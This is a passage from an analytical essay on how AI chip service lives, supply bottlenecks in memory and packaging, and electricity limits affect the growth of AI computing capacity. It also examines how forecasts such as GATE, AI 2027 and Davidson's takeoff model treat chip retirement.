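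Sustained exponential growth therefore needs either growing chip output or continuing gains in researchers per chip. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how investment in AI leads to automation, has an equation that separates these sources. The model measures "effective compute", which is computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Dividing the equation by effective compute gives

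growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency + new chips / stock − retirement rate

When chip output is constant, new chips and retirements eventually cancel out, and only the growth in software efficiency is left.

Software efficiency becomes harder to improve as it rises. In GATE, its growth rate is

θ × E^(−φ) × X^λ

where E is software efficiency, X is spending on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. Epoch AI sets φ at 0.32 and starts the model with software efficiency growing 70% a year. If research spending then stayed constant, the growth rate would halve in about four and a half years, by which time software would be about nine times as efficient. GATE also has an upper limit on software efficiency, which would slow progress further. Spending is only a stand-in for the number of AI researchers, but a fixed number of researchers would have the same problem.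 They would keep making progress, but more and more slowly.

If factories made the same number of chips every year, but each year's chips had 1.35 times the capacity of the previous year's, output in H100-equivalents would still grow by 35% a year, and the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. AI 2027 uses this trend for performance per unit of chip area. Replacement would take 41% of output with three-year lives and 17% with six-year lives. The stock would stop growing only if chip designs also stopped improving, or if factories made fewer chips each year.

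### What could slow chip output

An accelerator needs three inputs that are hard to obtain: an advanced logic die (the processor itself), high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on chip production that year.

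Given these shares, AI companies could in principle get about eight times as much advanced logic by outbidding phone and computer makers. But buying all the remaining high-bandwidth memory would give them at most 11% more memory. Beyond that, chip output can grow only if factories make more memory or designers use less of it per chip.

Epoch AI lists logic as a bottleneck too in its database of chip components, and says that all three inputs have been in tight supply since 2023. That is consistent with the 12% figure, since even a small buyer can struggle to get more from factories already busy with orders from Apple and Qualcomm. But a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is harder to get around, because only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity and AI chips already use nearly all of it.

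Supply has still grown fast. Micron put the market for this memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, up 94%, though some of that may reflect higher prices. Packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI uses. Its yearly growth slowed from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold. Multiplying 1.9 by the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips gives about 2.5, close to the recent growth in computing capacity.

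AI 2027 expected these limits to restrict production more. Its 2025 forecast assumed that memory and packaging capacity would each double every year, but that the products would become harder to make. Memory makers, for example, are moving from stacks of eight chips to stacks of 12 and 16. The forecast therefore projected that the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027, and then about 1.25-fold a year because of a shortage of logic wafers.

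With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing capacity produced each year would then grow about 1.7-fold annually after 2027. At that rate, keeping chips for six years instead of three would add 21% to the stock, compared with 6% at 2.5-fold growth. This effect would be larger than it is now, but still smaller than half a year's growth.

Epoch AI has found no firm evidence yet that chip output is slowing, but its component shares are for 2025, so they cannot show whether memory became scarcer in 2026.

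A memory shortage would slow growth in the number of AI researchers more than growth in H100-equivalents. If the amount of memory stayed constant while processors kept improving, each year's chips would perform more operations per second but have no more room for the models and their contexts. The chip stock, measured in H100-equivalents, would keep growing, but the number of agents it could run would grow much less.

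Such a shortage might not last long enough for service life to matter much. GATE cites a study by VerWey in which 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. If output were flat for two years while companies built new factories, the stock of chips would be 15% larger with a six-year service life than with a three-year one. The difference would reach 100% only if output stayed flat for six years.

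A lack of funding could limit chip output for longer than a shortage of memory. AI 2027 put worldwide spending on AI data centres at $400 billion in 2025. If it grew by 70% a year, like the largest cloud companies' capital spending, it would reach about $5.7 trillion in 2030. Investors will probably refuse to fund this growth well before 2030 unless AI revenue grows at a similar pace.

### Retirement in forecasts of AI progress

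Researchers who forecast AI progress treat chip retirement in different ways, but it has little effect on most of their results. It matters most in GATE, where Epoch AI assumes that 30% of the chip stock is lost each year.

The 30% comes from the Titan supercomputer. Epoch AI says that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and takes the inverse of this as the yearly failure rate. The inverse is 36%, a little higher than the assumed 30%. Titan's hardware faults make it a poor guide to modern accelerators, and GATE notes that the GPUs installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. The replacement rate on Delta was far lower.

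GATE also attributes the high rate to obsolescence. But it measures the stock of chips in operations per year, so obsolescence should raise the rate only when it leads owners to switch chips off. A constant rate of 30% a year implies an average chip life of 3.3 years, so 30% is easier to defend as a guess about how quickly owners replace chips than as a failure rate.

With output growing 2.5-fold a year, a 30% loss rate makes the stock 25% smaller than it would be without retirements. This reduction is small compared with GATE's other uncertainties. For example, Epoch AI considers values spanning eight orders of magnitude, from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, for the effective compute needed to train an AI system that could do every task in the economy.

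The rate has a larger effect on the cost of expansion. GATE makes chips more expensive the faster the stock grows, to represent bottlenecks in the supply chain. At its default settings, the cost of new chips for a stock of a given size is proportional to

(1 + 2x)^4 − 1

where x is the yearly rate of new output divided by the stock. To keep the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, x must be about 0.93 if 1% of the chips retire each year and 1.22 if 30% do. The higher retirement rate makes this growth about 2.1 times as expensive. Investment in GATE responds to costs, so an overestimate of retirements could slow the growth of the stock as well as reduce its size. It would also lower the level at which the stock settled if output became constant, to 3.3 years of output instead of six with six-year lives.

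AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* says in a footnote that chips are usable for roughly four years. It projects yearly output of 2, 5, 11, 25 and 60 million H100e from 2023 to 2027, on top of about 2 million from earlier years. The last four years add up to 101 million H100e at the end of 2027, which the forecast rounds to 100 million. If chips lasted three years, the total would be 96 million, and if none were retired, it would be 105 million.

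The choice of a four-year chip life hardly affects the forecast's main result, that the leading company could run about 600,000 copies of its AI researchers by the end of 2027. A three-year life would reduce that number by about 5%, or 30,000 copies. The size of the model matters far more, and AI 2027 assumes that it shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during that year. The four-year life would become important only if someone extended the forecast into a period of slow growth.

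In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from growth rates instead of counting chips. They estimate that the computing capacity available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each year models need about a tenth as much computing to run at a given level of ability. Multiplying the two gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year. The calculation has no separate term for chip retirement, and doesn't need one while chip output grows steadily.

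The omission could matter in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which covers the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort. Computing capacity doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold each year, so total AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold over the decade. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take a 600-fold increase, or 10,000-fold with a generous allowance for delays from physical experiments and equipment.

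Suppose chip output instead levelled off at the start of that decade, after growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock of chips would grow 2.9-fold in total with three-year lives and 5.5-fold with six-year lives. Efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year would multiply research effort by another 10,000, for a total increase of about 29,000-fold or 55,000-fold. Both are above the 10,000-fold threshold, so their conclusion would hold with either service life. The margin would be far smaller than the thousandfold margin in their scenario, though, and efficiency might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer new chips for experiments.

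Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His model's median estimate is 3.6 years, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Both milestones require enough chips to run AI systems in place of the people who do those tasks. Davidson expects demand for AI chips to rise so much that their supply becomes the key limit on how many AI systems can run.

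Shorter service lives would have little effect on that duration if chip output grew steadily throughout. With output growing 1.5-fold a year, a stock of chips with three-year lives reaches any given size about eight months later than one with six-year lives, so both milestones would be delayed equally and the time between them would stay the same. The transition would take longer if output levelled off partway through, before there were enough chips to replace all the workers. A stock with three-year lives might then stop growing before it reached the required size, while one with six-year lives could grow up to twice as large and reach it.

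## Fleets limited by electricity instead of chips

If chips are scarce, switching off a working one leaves fewer AI researchers. If chips are plentiful and electricity is scarce, switching one off can leave more of them, because a newer chip would do more work with the same power. The number of researchers is then

power available × average researchers per watt

where the power is what owners give to running AI researchers. Every old chip that stays in service lowers the average.

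### Fixed power and improving chips

Suppose a company has a fixed power connection and replaces the same share of its chips, measured by power, every year. With a fixed service life of L years, the ages of its chips are evenly spread between zero and L. The newest chips run w researchers per watt, and w grows at a continuous rate h. A chip that is *a* years old then runs w × e^(−ha) researchers per watt, and the average for the fleet is

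(1/L) × ∫ w × e^(−ha) da = w × (1 − e^(−hL)) / (hL)

with the integral running from zero to L.

If efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year, h is about 0.336. The fleet's average efficiency is then 63% of the newest chips' if chips are replaced after three years and 43% if they are replaced after six, so the company can run 47% more researchers by replacing its chips after three years instead of six. It also has to buy twice as many chips each year, because it replaces a third of its fleet instead of a sixth.

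The long-run growth rate is the same whether chips are retired after three years or six. If the newest chips go from 100 researchers per kilowatt to 140 in a year, the three-year fleet's average rises from 63 to 88 and the six-year fleet's from 43 to 60, so both grow 1.4-fold. If a company switched from six-year to three-year lives, its fleet's average would grow by about 59% a year instead of 40% during the three years of the switch. Growth would then return to 40%, and the fleet would stay about 14 months ahead of where it would have been without the switch.

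Computing capacity therefore keeps growing on a fixed power supply as long as chips become more efficient. When chips are the limit instead, capacity stops growing once owners install only as much each year as they retire.

The formula assumes that software improves old and new chips equally. If engineers tune their code only for new chips, the old ones fall behind faster and h is effectively higher.

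### When the power supply is growing too

The 47% applies to a fleet whose power never increases, such as a single building with a full connection. If the supply is growing, most chips are young whatever their service life, so early replacement gains less. With power multiplying by Q each year and efficiency by H, cutting the life from six years to three multiplies the number of researchers by

(1 + Q^(−3)) / (1 + (Q × H)^(−3))

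Constant power means Q = 1. The table also shows the case where power doubles every year.

| Yearly gain in researchers per watt (H) | Fleet average, three-year life | Fleet average, six-year life | Extra researchers from the shorter life, constant power | Extra researchers from the shorter life, power doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77% | 61% | 27% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 63% | 43% | 47% | 8% |
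| 2.0 | 42% | 24% | 78% | 11% |
| 2.9 | 30% | 16% | 92% | 12% |

The two averages are expressed as a share of the newest chips' efficiency, with power held constant. However fast chips improve, halving their service life can't quite double the number of AI researchers if power is constant, and can't add more than 12.5% if power doubles every year.

So a shorter chip life adds about 8% to a power-limited fleet whose power supply doubles each year, but removes about 6% from a chip-limited stock whose output grows 2.5-fold a year. The effect is even smaller for a company growing as quickly as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 and increased its computing capacity about fourfold each year, which implies efficiency rose about 1.33-fold a year. At those rates, three-year chip lives would give OpenAI only 2% more computing capacity than six-year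 lives.

### Measured gains per watt

The 1.4-fold annual figure follows from a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading GPUs and TPUs have historically doubled their 16-bit operations per watt at that pace. More recent data on whole sites show a similar rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.43-fold a year.

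Chips have improved much faster at running agents. The first results from the AgentPerf benchmark, in June 2026, show how many coding agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro each system could serve per megawatt. Artificial Analysis reports a "step change" from Hopper to Blackwell. It measured the power drawn by the accelerators and their memory during the test, but not by ordinary processors, networking or cooling.

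In Nvidia's AgentPerf figures for a minimum speed of 30 tokens a second, a rack of GB300s served 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 served 2,600, a 24-fold difference. Nvidia's headline claim is "up to 20x", and the minimum speeds it lists differ from those on the Artificial Analysis launch page, so the two companies may be describing different versions of the test.

Nvidia also reports the number of agents per chip, 57.5 for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. Dividing the two sets of figures gives a power draw of about 940 watts per GB300 and 540 per H200. At those levels, the GB300's peak 8-bit operations per watt are only 1.4 times the H200's. Using the GB300's faster 4-bit format raises the advantage to only about 4.3 times. The rest of the 24-fold gap must come from software, memory and faster links between chips.

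Part of the gap reflects how much work engineers put into each system. Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself and warned that this configuration might have more room for improvement. A smaller model would probably narrow the gap because it would leave an H200 more spare memory.

The GB300 came about three years after the first Hopper chips, so a 24-fold gain is roughly 2.9-fold a year, as shown in the last row of the table. That pace is unlikely to last because it includes the one-time move to 72-chip racks.

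Early results for the next generation, Rubin, vary widely with speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares output per megawatt, counting all the power a utility must provide. A Rubin rack produced about twice as much per megawatt as a GB300 rack at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as much at 200. The Rubin figures come from CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. The tests used an older model, DeepSeek R1, answering single requests of about 8,000 tokens.

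CoreWeave's own comparison shows a tenfold gain, but it measures Rubin against a GB200 running 2025 software. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 30-fold over the GB300 on recorded coding sessions, though SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results. Ibarra and colleagues expect long agent sessions to suit Rubin better than CoreWeave's test did, because Rubin has more memory bandwidth. The gain for AI researchers could therefore be well above twofold, but the 30-fold figure is Nvidia's best case for its own chip.

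Future AgentPerf results will not be directly comparable with the launch results. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark now reports total tokens per second at each speed instead of a maximum number of agents, and covers more models, including Kimi K3.

Gains of this size change the result for a company with a million H100s and a million GB300s. If each H100 is treated as an H200, AgentPerf's per-chip figures imply that retiring the H100s and leaving their power unused would reduce the number of agents the company could run by about 2%, compared with 4% by Epoch AI's index. But retiring them would also free about 540 megawatts, enough to power about 575,000 more GB300s, and with those installed the company could run about 54% more agents than before.

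### Does power or chip supply set the limit now?

刘 (2026) writes in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that electricity has replaced chips as the main bottleneck in the United States. According to the website Data Center Map, operating American data centres of all kinds need 49.2 gigawatts, those under construction would need another 69.6, and planned ones another 276.3. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 short, or 33 short after counting gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear plants at the sites.

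These forecasts depend on companies getting enough chips to fill the buildings, which can be roughly checked against sales data. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so with the same overhead it needs about one kilowatt per H100e. If the chips produced in 2026 total about 33 million H100e and are similar to the B200, they will need roughly 33 gigawatts, more than all the chips from earlier years combined.

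Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. If the same share of the 2026 chips goes there, they would need about 24 gigawatts, almost half of what the country's operating data centres need.

Power capacity has been growing quickly as well. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At that rate, the record would double about every 16 months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI lists planned sites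 only once construction has started, and it may still add larger ones.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the United States will probably produce enough electricity. Energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. The harder problem has been getting connected to the grid, and companies have responded by generating electricity on site, mostly from natural gas. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days.

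That was fast for one site, but supplying 33 gigawatts would take about 235 such sites. Construction of on-site power also lags behind announced plans. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts proposed on-site capacity at data centres at 70 gigawatts, of which only 5.6 are under construction. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow progress to technical and financial hurdles. One difficulty is that a small local power plant cannot easily follow the wide, rapid swings in an AI data centre's demand.

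Delays have already affected individual projects. 刘 reports that in September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a large data centre in New Mexico, after local regulators blocked a permit for the site's gas pipeline. Oracle will delay its payments if the site does not open on time in 2028. The unsold Nvidia servers of late November are closer to a case of chips with nowhere to run, since delays in building data centres were one of several causes. It is unclear how many of those servers went unsold only because there was no powered building for them.

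If power were the main limit everywhere, owners should have been removing old chips to make room for new ones. The rental market showed little sign of this up to September 2026, since the listed capacity of older A100s was still growing. Companies that use their own chips do not appear in those listings and may have behaved differently. Amazon did retire some equipment early, but it cited the pace of technological change rather than a lack of power.

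The two limits can also apply in different places at once. A company with a full building in Virginia and an unfinished one in Texas might, a year later, be short of power in Virginia and of chips in Texas. When new chips are scarce, it makes sense to fill empty slots first, because chips placed there add to the fleet without displacing anything. Early replacement raises the total only when there are more new chips than empty slots.

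### Adding power at a new site

A company can also get 47% more work by keeping its chips for six years and adding 47% more power, which means buying fewer chips each year. With Epoch AI's 2.5-fold overhead, a one-gigawatt site holds about 400,000 B200s, and replacing them every three years means buying about 133,000 a year. A 1.47-gigawatt fleet that keeps its chips for six years would do the same work and need about 98,000 new chips a year.

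Replacing chips faster means buying about 36,000 more a year, which costs $2.7 billion at $75,000 each. It would be cheaper only if the extra 0.47 gigawatts, including the buildings, cost more than that per year. The electricity itself would cost less than $0.4 billion a year at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that can get the power would usually save money by adding it and keeping its old chips running.

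The main obstacle is time. According to Epoch AI's data-centre page, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a company waiting for a grid connection or permit may need longer. Some developers are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators because new gas turbines are hard to get. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy told Xinhua that speed matters more to these developers than cost or efficiency, and that a site with converted engines can be running in two years.

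Jensen Huang has estimated that each quarter of delay to a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. That is $40 million a year per megawatt, which matches what CoreWeave earns on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts bring in less than half as much, so Huang's figure is realistic only during a shortage. Even so, a two-year wait could cost far more than the additional chips, so an owner whose site is full has a reason to replace its old chips while the new site is under construction.

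### Refitting an old building

New chips may not fit in the space the old ones leave. The 72 chips in a GB300 rack drew about 67 kilowatts in AgentPerf, as much as 125 H200s, which would fill 16 eight-chip servers. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that within a few years, AI data centres will use as much power in the space of a refrigerator as 65 households do at peak demand, and that each rack will give off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. The changes it lists also include the weight of the racks and a shift to high-voltage direct current. A building designed for air-cooled servers may need liquid cooling, new wiring and stronger floors, even if its power connection is large enough.

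A refit also takes the old chips out of service for a while, but little work is lost if they are much less efficient than the new ones. If new chips do 24 times as much work per watt, closing a hall for six months loses about as much work as the new chips would do in a week. If efficiency has improved only 1.4-fold a year and the old chips are three years old, the same closure loses about two months of the new chips' work. The owner would lose more if new chips sat in storage because the refit was late.

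Better cooling can free some of a site's electricity for computing. Epoch AI assumes, unless it has better information, that a site's total peak power is about 1.2 times the power its computing equipment draws at the large cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. Lowering that ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 would let an owner run 17% more computing equipment on the same connection. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can use coolant at 45°C, so a custom-built data centre could do without chillers, but most existing buildings have to accommodate a range of systems.

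Owners who don't want to rebuild can try to fit more chips under the same power limit, because chips often draw less than their rated maximum. The H200s in AgentPerf drew about 540 watts and are rated for 700. Nvidia says its power-management software allows up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. If every added chip worked at full speed, 40% more GPUs would add almost as much work as cutting service lives from six years to three, without retiring any chips. The gain will be smaller when all the chips are busy, because the software must slow some of them down to stay within the limit.
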